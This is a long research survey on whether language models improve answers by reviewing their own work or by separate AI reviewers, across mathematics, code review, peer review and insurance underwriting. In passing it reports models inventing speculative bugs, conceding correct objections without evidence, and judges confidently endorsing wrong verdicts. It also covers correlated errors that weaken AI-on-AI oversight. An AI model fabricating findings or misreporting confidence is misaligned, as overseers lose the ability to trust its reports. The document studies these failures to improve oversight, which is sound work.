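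This test separates finding an error from repairing it, which the 2023 work tended to treat as one ability. Finding the error was the main obstacle for PaLM 2, but for Llama and Mistral in this test, knowing that an error existed was far from enough. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the Claude model recognised only 10% of its errors but repaired 29%, so most of its repairs must have come from solving the problem again. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% but repaired slightly fewer than Claude. Both models repaired fewer errors when they were also given their own guess about where the mistake was, probably because a wrong guess directed them to the wrong step.

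Tao and colleagues conclude more generally that a model rereading its own answer cannot reduce its uncertainty about the truth without outside information. This is correct when the model lacks a fact, such as the date of the physiotherapy patient's operation. It doesn't follow when the question already determines the answer and the model hasn't done enough computation to find it. Self-critique improves answers to the logic puzzles without adding any facts, because extra computation can bring out what the input already implies.

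### Can it tell which of its answers are wrong?

Self-critique can reduce error to some extent. In Tao and colleagues' multiple-choice test, models changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones. Accuracy still barely changed, possibly because the ratio needed to break even is high. If a model is 80% accurate and a third of its changes to wrong answers produce the right answer, it must change wrong answers 12 times as often as right ones to keep its accuracy the same.

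The same experiment had each model take the test ten times with its first answer in view and, as a control, ten times without it. Four of the five models did no better or worse when they could see their first answer, and Claude 3.5 did slightly worse. On another task, 250 questions about the order of events, Claude scored 54.8% with its first answer in view and 53.0% without it. The difference is statistically significant in the paper's results, although its text says that no such gain occurred.

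People did better under the same procedure. Non-expert annotators raised their average score on the multiple-choice questions from 83% to 88%. They also got better at estimating the star ratings behind film reviews, while all five models got worse. On that task, the models changed right and wrong estimates at nearly the same rate. But the instructions presented every first answer, including the model's own, as the work of "another annotator" and asked whether the reviewer agreed. When Tao and colleagues asked for changes only where the model could identify a specific error, it revised much less and the decline on film ratings shrank but did not disappear.

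The wording of the review instructions is one reason models reject their own correct answers, as Gemini did in Tanveer's experiment. Huang and colleagues tried several prompts asking Llama 2 to review its answers to school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when the prompt asked it to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain its verdict. A model that has to produce criticism will usually produce some, and it then treats that criticism as a reason to change its answer.

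A more thorough check can raise more false alarms. Tyen and colleagues found that models judged flawless solutions less accurately when they assessed each step separately. The researchers suggest that each additional judgement is another chance to raise a false alarm. If a model wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will object to at least one step in about 40% of sound ten-step solutions.

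Some models revise nearly all of their answers. In a word game that Stav and colleagues tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. A revision rate this high is a warning sign, and an operator can detect it without knowing the right answers.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) tests one remedy, a gate that decides whether an answer should be reconsidered before the model writes a revision. On yes-or-no reading questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered 85.1% correctly with the gate and at most 84.1% without it. The study does not treat such differences as statistically established.

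### Fixed options and open answers

*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on questions about ambiguous pronouns and common misconceptions. The models answered the same questions once in their own words and once by choosing from a list, then reviewed their answers for up to five rounds. When answering in their own words, they made many changes, both for better and for worse. Early changes were often improvements, but harmful ones became more common in later rounds. When choosing from a list, the models rarely changed an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

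Self-critique can reduce accuracy, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule that it is safe but useless for choices such as an insurer's "approve" or "deny". GPT-3.5 lost half its accuracy on multiple-choice questions in Huang and colleagues' experiment, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues found more damage on yes-or-no questions than on mathematics. Rahmani and colleagues saw little change, possibly because their prompt only asked the model to review its previous responses, without telling it to look for faults. They also used other models to score the open answers, and inconsistent scoring could make an answer appear to switch between right and wrong when only its wording had changed.

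### What newer models have changed

The 2023 finding that self-critique lowers accuracy on reasoning tasks no longer holds in every case. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested a range of correction methods on models from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1. Their benchmark, CorrectBench, has about 100 questions from each of seven sets covering everyday knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. In one method, chain-of-verification, the model writes questions that would expose errors in its draft, answers them and revises. Averaged over the models, this raised accuracy on school mathematics from 86.5% to 92.2% and on harder mathematics from 75.1% to 79.3%. Another method, Reflexion, lowered the school mathematics score by 19 points when used without outside tools.

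However, asking for step-by-step reasoning from the start brought accuracy on school mathematics to 92.0%, so the verification questions added almost nothing there. The largest gains, around 20 points, came on graduate-level science questions where the models had started at 18.6%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so something was probably wrong with how the experiment elicited or scored the first answers.

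Tie and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult sets, where chain-of-verification repaired 40.8% of wrong answers and damaged 7.5% of right ones. They take this as evidence of effective self-correction. But their rates for each set, combined with Claude's starting accuracy, imply an accuracy gain of about 19 points on the suspect science questions and less than half a point on the other two sets, where Claude began above 80%.

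More recent models gain or lose a little accuracy. In Stav and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro corrected all its errors on the logic puzzles, going from 97% to 100%, and rose from 80.9% to 82.3% on open-answer reasoning questions. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2% to 83.1%. On very difficult expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 16% of its wrong answers and changed 27% of its right ones to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 35.4%, because most of its answers were wrong to begin with.

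The effects are probably small because these models already check their work before they answer. Reasoning models test and discard ideas in long written working, so a separate review has less left to find. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) offers this explanation for why reviewing their own code had opposite effects on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Claude spent 86 seconds on each first draft and may have caught most of the errors that a reader could see, while GPT-5.5 spent 39 seconds and seems to have left more of them. These are the newest commercial models in any of the experiments described here, and both already have successors.

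Checking during the first answer can go wrong in the same way as a separate review. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) controlled how long two open models reasoned about 60 competition mathematics problems, adding the word "Wait" to keep a model going when it was about to stop early. DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy rose from 28.2% with 500 tokens to 55.8% with 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% with 16,000. That drop is about half a problem out of 60, so it's weak evidence by itself. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the model's accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points, or about five questions, between 10,000 and 16,000 tokens.

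Zhou and colleagues read the model's working in 80 cases where a right answer had become wrong. In 54 of them, the model had explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In one counting problem, it correctly reached 220, questioned whether it had counted some boundary cases twice, and settled on 198. In another 16 cases, it tried a second method and carried it out incorrectly. Accuracy peaked after about 1,500 tokens on easy problems and about 8,000 on the hardest, so an instruction to keep checking can help with one problem and harm another.

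### The olympiad pipeline

The best evidence for self-critique comes from mathematical proofs. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) tested language models on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, without web search, code or other tools.

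The procedure works as follows:

1. The model writes a proof, under instructions that value rigour over reaching a final answer.
2. It reviews and improves its own draft.
3. Under a different prompt, it checks the proof line by line and lists every problem, without trying to fix any.
4. Optionally, it goes through the list and deletes objections that are mistaken.
5. It revises the proof and returns to step 3.
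6. It accepts a proof only after five clean checks, and abandons one that keeps failing.

The checking prompt distinguishes critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where a claim may be true but the proof doesn't establish it. Both count against the proof, and a correct final answer gets no credit if the reasoning doesn't support it. If the solver rejects an objection, it still rewrites the passage to prevent the misunderstanding.

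For comparison, Huang and Yang cite an independent evaluation by MathArena. Each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose the best, which human graders then marked. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%, compared with about 86% for the pipeline. MathArena later ran the pipeline on a contest for university students, where Gemini scored 94.5% with it and 57.7% without it.

This procedure differs from asking a model to check its work in three ways. The starting accuracy is only 38%, so a review helps as long as its repair rate is more than about 0.6 times its damage rate. A false rejection does less harm than in an ordinary review, because it leads to more work on the proof or a fresh attempt, which mainly takes extra computing time. And the procedure can end by reporting that it found no solution, an option the models in the multiple-choice experiments didn't have.

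Repeated checks make acceptance much stricter. Suppose one check misses a fatal error 30% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound proof 10% of the time. If the checks were independent, a bad proof would pass all five about once in 400 attempts, while a sound one would pass 59% of the time. Checks by the same model are not independent, since it may overlook the same error every time, so the real protection must be weaker. Huang and Yang report that the checker seldom missed critical errors, but this is an impression from long use, and they did not measure its accuracy.

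It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from criticism. Gemini could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and it nearly always used them all on the first draft. Step 2 gave it up to 32,768 more, and Huang and Yang saw the proofs improve noticeably at that point, before any formal check. Each of the 32 solutions in the comparison was limited to the tokens of a single call. A fairer test would give each of those attempts as much total reasoning as the full procedure, but without the checker.

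The pipeline meets the condition that no new information enters. But the checker has its own prompt and a narrower job than the solver, so it is close to a separate reviewer running on the same model. Proofs are also unusually well suited to this kind of checking, because they contain everything a checker needs.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a successor, built on the open model Nemotron-3-Ultra, that scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 olympiad, enough for a gold medal, again without outside tools. The system combined several differently trained versions of the model, so it was not self-critique in the strictest sense. Its developers credit these versions, the refinement of proofs in response to checks, and the large amount of computation used for the final selection. They also found that aggressive filtering threw out unfinished attempts that later led to correct proofs,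 so the system kept promising candidates from one round to the next.

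## Review by a separate system

OpenAI built CriticGPT, an early example of a separate reviewer, to help the people who rate its chatbot's answers, because they often miss faults in code. CriticGPT is a language model that writes critiques of the code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and that it caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code. It also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

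There are several reasons to expect a separate reviewer to do better than a model rereading its own work. It may make different errors from the decision maker, and so catch what the decision maker missed. It did not produce the first answer, so it is not defending its own work. And if it is told to object, it may check more thoroughly.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

A reviewer adds little if it is wrong about the same cases as the decision maker. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that each judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

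p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose the decision maker accepts 10% of false claims and the reviewer accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, 0.5% of false claims would get past both, so the reviewer would miss one in twenty of the decision maker's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5% get past both, and the reviewer misses one in four.

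A correlation of 0.3 is realistic, though the true figure may be higher. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

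That statistic doesn't measure how often a reviewer fails on the questions that the decision maker gets wrong. On yes-or-no questions, the statistic would be 100% for any pair of models, since there is only one wrong answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy and again found, among 130 models, that mistakes overlapped more as models became more accurate, even across developers.

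Newer models still fail on some of the same problems. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so pairwise figures can understate how often a whole group is wrong. Seventeen problems is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure. If the failures are real, choosing among the 67 answers could not get those problems right, although a reviewer that prompted a new attempt might.

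Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, n judges with an average correlation of ρ provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so these nine were equivalent to 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to about 2.6. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, so unanimity was much weaker evidence than it appeared. Answers counted as correct if they matched the majority view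 of 100 people, who disagreed about many of the items.

### Does it help to use another company's model?

A common remedy is to use a reviewer from a different model family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) supports this. Lu, Teehan and colleagues had models judge solutions to problems in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and estimated how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept trying until the reviewer accepted its answer. The estimated gains were smallest when a model judged its own solutions and largest when it judged those of another family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

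Gorbett and colleagues found almost no benefit from pairing models from different families. They tested 15 open models using probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs. Shared errors depend on each model's accuracy as well as on the correlation, so an inaccurate reviewer from another family can be worse than an accurate one from the same family.

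The two experiments measured different things. Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge the same short statements, while Lu and colleagues had one model judge another's output, which can mislead the reviewer when it resembles the reviewer's own. Lu and colleagues also averaged their gains over many solvers, including some much weaker than the reviewer, and weak solvers leave more errors to catch. A reviewer from another model family is probably better if it is equally accurate, but how much better is unsettled.

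An operator can look for shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. When corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their text answers, depending on the dataset. It can't expose the rest, because two models that consistently reject the true statement and accept the false one look just like two models that are right.

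### Favouring familiar answers

A language model may judge answers too favorably when they resemble its own. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without a reference solution. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the nine, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions with known answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

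So a reviewer can be biased toward an answer it did not write. Self-review is also not always lenient. In Tanveer's experiment, Gemini rejected more of its own wrong answers than a reviewer from another model family did, but it also rejected far more of its own right answers. Having a different model review the answer removes one source of bias, and the remaining bias depends on how similar the two models are.

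### What an order to object achieves

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reviewer's instructions matter. They planted 357 errors in copies of 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 on machine learning. The errors were in citations, calculations, mathematics or the general argument, and ranged from subtle to blatant. Twelve automated reviewers then read the altered copies and an unaltered copy of each paper.

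Some reviewers received one sentence asking for a referee report, while others received 978 lines of instructions on what to check and how. One system, Claude Code, is an agent that can run programs and fetch papers. Another, Skepthical, is the researchers' own system and combines models from three companies with tools for checking algebra, calculations and citations.

| Reviewer | Instructions | Astrophysics errors found | Machine-learning errors found |
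|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | One sentence | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | Detailed | 61.0% | 73.3% |
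| Skepthical | Its own | 70.6% | 76.7% |

Detailed instructions made most reviewers find many more errors, although the choice of model mattered at least as much. Claude Code wrote and ran 21 longer scripts to check the astrophysics papers when given the detailed prompt, and none when given the single sentence. The detailed prompt lists what to check as well as telling the reviewer to object, so the experiment supports giving reviewers a specific job. It gives little support to simply demanding criticism, which in the self-critique experiments often led models to abandon right answers.

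Zubeldia and colleagues used the unaltered copies to measure false alarms. Because published papers contain errors that nobody planted, they had other models and automatic checks assess each objection instead of counting every one as false. This avoids a weakness of Song's planted-error test. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly false. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections with the short prompt, of which 12 were false, and 69 with the detailed prompt, of which 9 were false. With the detailed prompt, it found more planted errors and raised fewer false alarms, although the false share of its objections rose from 9% to 13%.

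Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of objections to the general argument. An operator could reasonably require more evidence for an objection to the mathematics than for one to the general argument.

These percentages are shares of objections, not damage rates, and nobody revised the papers in response. The scoring also has weak points, since Skepthical's own mathematics module decided which mathematical objections were false, including those Skepthical had raised, and a person checked the scoring of detected errors for only one paper. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a shorter version of the detailed prompt, it found 68.9% of the astrophysics errors and 76.1% of the machine-learning errors, which left Skepthical with almost no lead.

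### The Adversarial Review protocol

Qiu and Gill built their code-review protocol by starting from a model that writes code without any review and adding one element at a time. The finished version has three roles, all of which they gave to Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. The main agent writes the code and keeps a log of changes.
2. The protocol freezes the code, so that nobody can edit it during the review.
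3. The reviewer reads the code and writes a review.
4. A critic in a fresh session examines the review and accepts or challenges it.
5. If the critic challenges it, the reviewer responds with a revised review. They continue until they agree, or for at most five rounds.
6. If they agreed at once and found no faults, the protocol accepts the code. Otherwise, the main agent edits the code in line with the agreed review, and a new review begins.

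Freezing the code separates the argument about what is wrong from the work of fixing it. The main agent doesn't act on an objection until the critic has examined it, which should reduce damage from false rejections.

Qiu and Gill compared the protocol with simpler designs on 105 programming tasks, 57 of them hard. A program succeeded if it passed a set of hidden tests.

| Method | Agents | All tasks passed | Hard tasks passed |
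|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| Self-refinement | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 of 57 |
| Two reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 of 57 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 of 57 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 of 57 |

In MARS, three reviewers assess the code without seeing one another's comments, and a fourth agent combines their reviews. (The paper's text gives its score as 85% in one place, but the table and the gaps that Qiu and Gill describe fit 82%.)

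One reviewer in a separate session did no better than self-refinement, and adding a second reviewer did not help. This is what one would expect if copies of the same model overlook the same bugs. Adversarial Review passed about ten more tasks than no review and five more than MARS, but the lead over MARS could easily be chance. Even if Adversarial Review passed every task that MARS passed and five more, a standard paired test would give a p-value of 0.06.

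Qiu and Gill attribute the gain to the exchange between reviewer and critic. However, the designs with one or two reviewers allowed a single edit, whereas Adversarial Review can send the code back for editing several times. The experiment can't separate the effect of the critic from the effects of the extra edits and computation.

The protocol also did best on 500 real issues from open-source projects, fixing 75.2%, compared with 71.6% for the same agent without review and 72.6% for MARS. It used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the agent without review. In one case, the critic noticed that the reviewer had misplaced the cause of a bug, and the resulting fix was the only one of the three to pass. In another, the task was to add one option to a program that writes tables. The agent without review did this in 24 lines and passed. Under Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked what would happen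 if a user called a different function, the critic did not object that this was outside the task, and the main agent made further changes that failed the tests.

### Agreement without evidence

The protocol did worse when Qiu and Gill tested the reviews themselves. For 100 real sets of proposed code changes, GPT-5.2 matched each method's comments to those that human reviewers had made. Each method's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, combines the share of its comments that matched a human one with the share of human comments that it found. Adversarial Review scored lowest at 0.457, compared with 0.495 for one reviewer, 0.501 for MARS and 0.503 for two reviewers.

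Two cases suggest why. In the first, the reviewer reported one real bug and a few tentative concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added a speculative bug of its own. A formatting step turned each point into a separate comment, and the judge counted three of the five as fabricated. In the second, the reviewer approved the code and the critic raised a concern that Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a general argument that cited no code, and the critic gave in, so the final review omitted the bug. MARS, whose reviewers do not talk to one another, did catch the bug.

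Because the protocol continued until the two agents agreed, either could end the exchange by giving in, and the result would look like independent confirmation. Qiu and Gill then changed only the prompts, adding the rule that distinguishes cited evidence from a mere concern. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of any method.

They made this change after studying failures on the same 100 sets of code changes and did not test it on new ones. The other methods also kept their original prompts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fitting the prompts to the test, and the lead over two reviewers is only 0.03. Another weakness of the measure is that a reviewer loses points for finding a real bug that the human reviewers missed. The two cases are better evidence than the final score because they show how requiring agreement can remove a correct objection.

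### A critic for insurance underwriting

Roy and Singh's underwriting system is closer to the decisions that affect people. With the critic, the agent's recommendation was right in 96% of 500 cases, up from 92% without it. The agent would have accepted 5 bad risks instead of 18, and declined 5 good ones instead of about 10. The other errors presumably involve the third possible recommendation, referring the case. The share of cases in which the agent made claims the file did not support fell from 11.3% to 3.8%.

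Roy and Singh don't report how many right recommendations became wrong, but their significance test allows a rough estimate because it compares the number of recommendations that improved with the number that got worse. For a net gain of 20, their p-value of 0.003 implies about 30 improvements and 10 losses. The repair rate would then be 75% and the damage rate about 2%. That is a ratio of roughly 35, well above the 11.5 that a decision maker with 92% accuracy needs to break even. Some of these changes may come from differences between the first drafts in the two runs rather than from the critic.

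Most of the benefit was in complex cases. Accuracy rose from 85% to 93% on the 150 complex cases and from 98% to 99% on the 100 simple ones. The critic caught 87% of the genuine problems, and about one in eight of its objections was wrong.

The same model served as both agent and critic in Roy and Singh's underwriting study. Qiu and Gill found no gain from that arrangement on programming tasks when they used a single reviewer. The type of error may explain why the critic helped in underwriting. Many underwriting errors are conflicts between the draft and the file, which a reader can find by comparing two passages. In 30 files where Roy and Singh had planted contradictions, the agent alone noticed 13 and the agent with its critic noticed 27. Finding a bug in a program often means working out the solution again, and a model that made a mistake the first time may repeat it. The underwriting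 agent and critic also shared some errors. For example, neither recognised that a daycare centre on one property triggered a special rule.

The study had no control condition that used the same amount of computation. The critic raised the model's cost from $0.29 to $0.55 per case, and the same money could have paid for a second independent draft. The critic's prompt also contained instructions, such as checking every stated fact against the submission, that Roy and Singh could have put in the first prompt. As Huang and colleagues showed for Self-Refine, better instructions can account for an entire apparent gain from review. The cases came from a curated dataset, and Roy and Singh treat their results as an upper bound on what an insurer would see.

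### Criticism that changes nothing

Correct criticism can also fail to improve the answer. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang and colleagues found that a pipeline with a dedicated reviewer solved fewer olympiad problems than an open discussion among equals, even though the reviewer's warnings were more often correct. When the pipeline's first answer was wrong, it repaired the answer in 11.0% of cases and failed to act on available criticism in 48.8%. The discussion repaired 25.7% and failed to act in 26.2%.

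The overall scores include further attempts after an outside evaluator had rejected an answer, which is help an ordinary decision maker doesn't get. On first submissions, the pipeline solved 72.8% of the problems, the discussion 78.6%, and a single model 57.4%. Review before submission seems to have helped a great deal in both designs. But over the whole run, the pipeline used about eight times as many tokens as the single model, and the discussion about thirteen times as many.

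The pipeline's resistance to objections also helped it keep right answers. When its reviewer wrongly objected to a right answer, the pipeline kept the answer 92% of the time, compared with 71% for the discussion. If wrong objections were equally common in both designs, the pipeline would have the better ratio of wrong answers corrected to right answers lost. The discussion did better on hard olympiad problems, but that advantage might therefore disappear or reverse on problems where most first answers are right.

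Attempts to make the solver give criticism more weight had mixed results. When Yang and colleagues required it to acknowledge each criticism, useful criticism changed the next answer only 17.5% of the time, down from 33.6%, and the overall score fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The solver could comply by acknowledging an objection without changing its answer. When they put the criticism directly into the text the solver was working from, the score rose to 86.3%, even though useful criticism changed the answer only 22.7% of the time, still less often than in the original pipeline. Uptake therefore can't fully explain the difference between the designs. In a smaller test with Google's Gemma 3 27B, the pipeline's reviewer was again more precise and uptake was again much lower, but the designs ranked differently overall.

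## Counter-evidence and the power to overrule

A decision maker should act on good objections and ignore bad ones. The most direct way to tell them apart is to ask for counter-evidence and check it.

In Tanveer's experiment, one reviewer answered a problem about bishops on a chessboard by asserting a formula for the maximum number without a derivation. The formula gives 42, but the right answer is 38. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) describes a better objection. Claude Haiku rejected a program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers because, from 35 and 21, the program moves to 14 and 21 and then repeats that step forever. Anyone can check this objection by running the program on 35 and 21, whether or not they trust Claude.

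*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim together with a "witness" that lets a verifier evaluate it. The witness can be a counterexample, a failing test, a violated constraint or an internal contradiction. In an insurance dispute, a cited document or a recomputed figure serves the same purpose.

### Moving the two rates apart

Requiring challengers to provide evidence should lower the damage rate because there is little evidence to find against a correct decision. A correct program has no input on which it fails, and a patient who never had surgery has no discharge letter for it. Requiring evidence should also raise the repair rate because a decision maker that ignores most criticism can safely act on an objection that has passed a check. The evidence often indicates the right replacement too. For example, a discharge letter gives the date of the operation.

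Suppose a reviewer rejects 85% of wrong yes-or-no decisions and 35% of right ones, the rates at which Gemini rejected its own olympiad solutions, and the decision maker reverses every decision the reviewer rejects. Review then adds more errors than it corrects if more than 71% of the original decisions were right. Now suppose the decision maker acts only on objections whose evidence passes a check, and that, to use invented figures, 60% of objections to wrong decisions and 3% of objections to right ones have such evidence. Review then corrects only 51% of wrong decisions, but it reverses only about 1% of right ones, so it reduces error unless more than 98% of the original decisions were right.

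Repairs fell in this example because the decision maker had been obeying every objection, so the new rule could only remove repairs. How many it removes depends on how many errors produce evidence that can be checked. *ProofPatch* (2026) presents a tool for reviewing mathematical statements translated into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. Counting only counterexamples and contradictory assumptions as evidence, the tool flagged 47 translations as unfaithful and was wrong about two. But its checks exposed only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful translations. The rest were true, consistent statements about the wrong thing, which a reviewer can discover only by reading the original text.

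### When evidence misleads

Checkable evidence helps only if someone checks it properly. In a case from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic correctly pointed out that a program fails when its input is 0. The judge, another language model, replied with a table that wrongly showed the program treating 0 as a special case and printing the right answer. The judge reported 99% confidence in its verdict, though running the program once with that input would have shown the verdict was wrong.

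Evidence can also be sound but irrelevant. A counterexample may refute a slightly stronger claim than the one in dispute, so *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026), a collection of refuted mathematical conjectures, includes only counterexamples that satisfy every assumption of the original conjecture. Selective evidence is harder to spot. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) describes repairs that work on the reviewer's example but fail on similar cases, and test results that became invalid when somebody changed the code again.

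A proposed correction can also serve as evidence. Jin and Chen (2026) found in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that models rejected more correct programs when they also had to explain the rejection and supply a fix. To correct this, they used a filter that runs the original program and the fix on the same tests, and reverses the rejection if the fix proves unnecessary. When Farrag repeated the work with six newer models, the filter reversed 62 of 195 false rejections, about a third.

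Farrag also found that some of the evidence was faulty. The released test code for one of the three benchmarks defined its checks but never ran them, so a program could pass even if its output was wrong. Counterexamples later exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed Farrag's own audit of the labels. Under the original scoring, reviewers that had to explain and fix errors rejected 20.3% of the supposedly correct programs, but many of those rejections turned out to be right. With corrected labels, and with each distinct program counted once, these reviewers rejected 5.9% of correct programs, compared with 3.7% for reviewers that gave only a verdict.

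At the corrected rates, asking for an explanation and a fix seems worthwhile. If 10 of 100 programs are faulty, it would add about two false rejections and produce about nine fixes that pass the tests.

It is less clear whether a model uses the test results it receives. Farrag cites an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which five of six reviewers rejected fewer acceptable code changes when they received official test results. In another, by Zhan and colleagues, merely telling two judges that all tests had passed made no significant difference.

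### Proposing errors and ruling on them

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, separate the search for errors from the decision about which errors matter. They consider research where models write many proofs, few are valid, and experts can read only some of them. Because rejecting a valid proof may lose a discovery, they limit the share of valid proofs that the system may reject, and try to reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit.

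Their procedure, OSVerify, has four steps:

1. A model splits the proof into two parts and, if they are long enough, splits each part again.
2. A proposer looks for errors in the whole proof and in every part. For each one it must identify the passage, explain what is wrong and trace the effect on the result.
3. A validator receives the problem, the full proof and one proposed error. It rules that the error is not real, that it is minor (real, but no reason to reject the proof), or that it is substantial.
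4. The validator repeats this ruling 16 times for each proposed error, and the system computes a score.

The scoring rule is

p(e) = share of rulings that call error e substantial

score = the largest p(e) among the proposed errors, or 0 if there are none

reject the proof if score ≥ t

The verdict depends on the worst surviving error because one fatal error is enough to invalidate a proof. Raising the threshold t protects more valid proofs from rejection but also lets more invalid ones through.

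A single false error report that passes validation is enough to reject a valid proof, so the validator has to be strict. Its prompt describes rejecting a valid proof as worse than missing an error. The validator has to restate the exact claim under attack and confirm that any counterexample satisfies all the claim's assumptions. If the proposer misread the passage, dropped a condition or used an invalid counterexample, the reported error is not real.

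The comparison method, voting, has the same model judge the whole proof 16 times and rejects the proof if enough verdicts are negative. The table gives the percentage of invalid proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones.

| Model and source of problems | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Putnam competition | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
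| gpt-oss-120b, Hard2Verify | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, First Proof (research problems) | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5 mini, Putnam competition | 58.1 | 82.9 | not tested |
| GPT-5 mini, Hard2Verify | 82.9 | 85.7 | not tested |
| GPT-5 mini, First Proof (research problems) | 42.6 | 60.0 | not tested |

Judging a single specific accusation seems to be easier for a model than judging a whole proof. Extra computation doesn't explain OSVerify's gain over voting. With about 128,000 tokens per proof on the Putnam problems, OSVerify rejected 86% of the invalid proofs and voting rejected 41%, and raising the number of votes from 16 to 64 did not help voting. A difference between models doesn't explain the gain either, since one model plays both roles in the version without the extra training.

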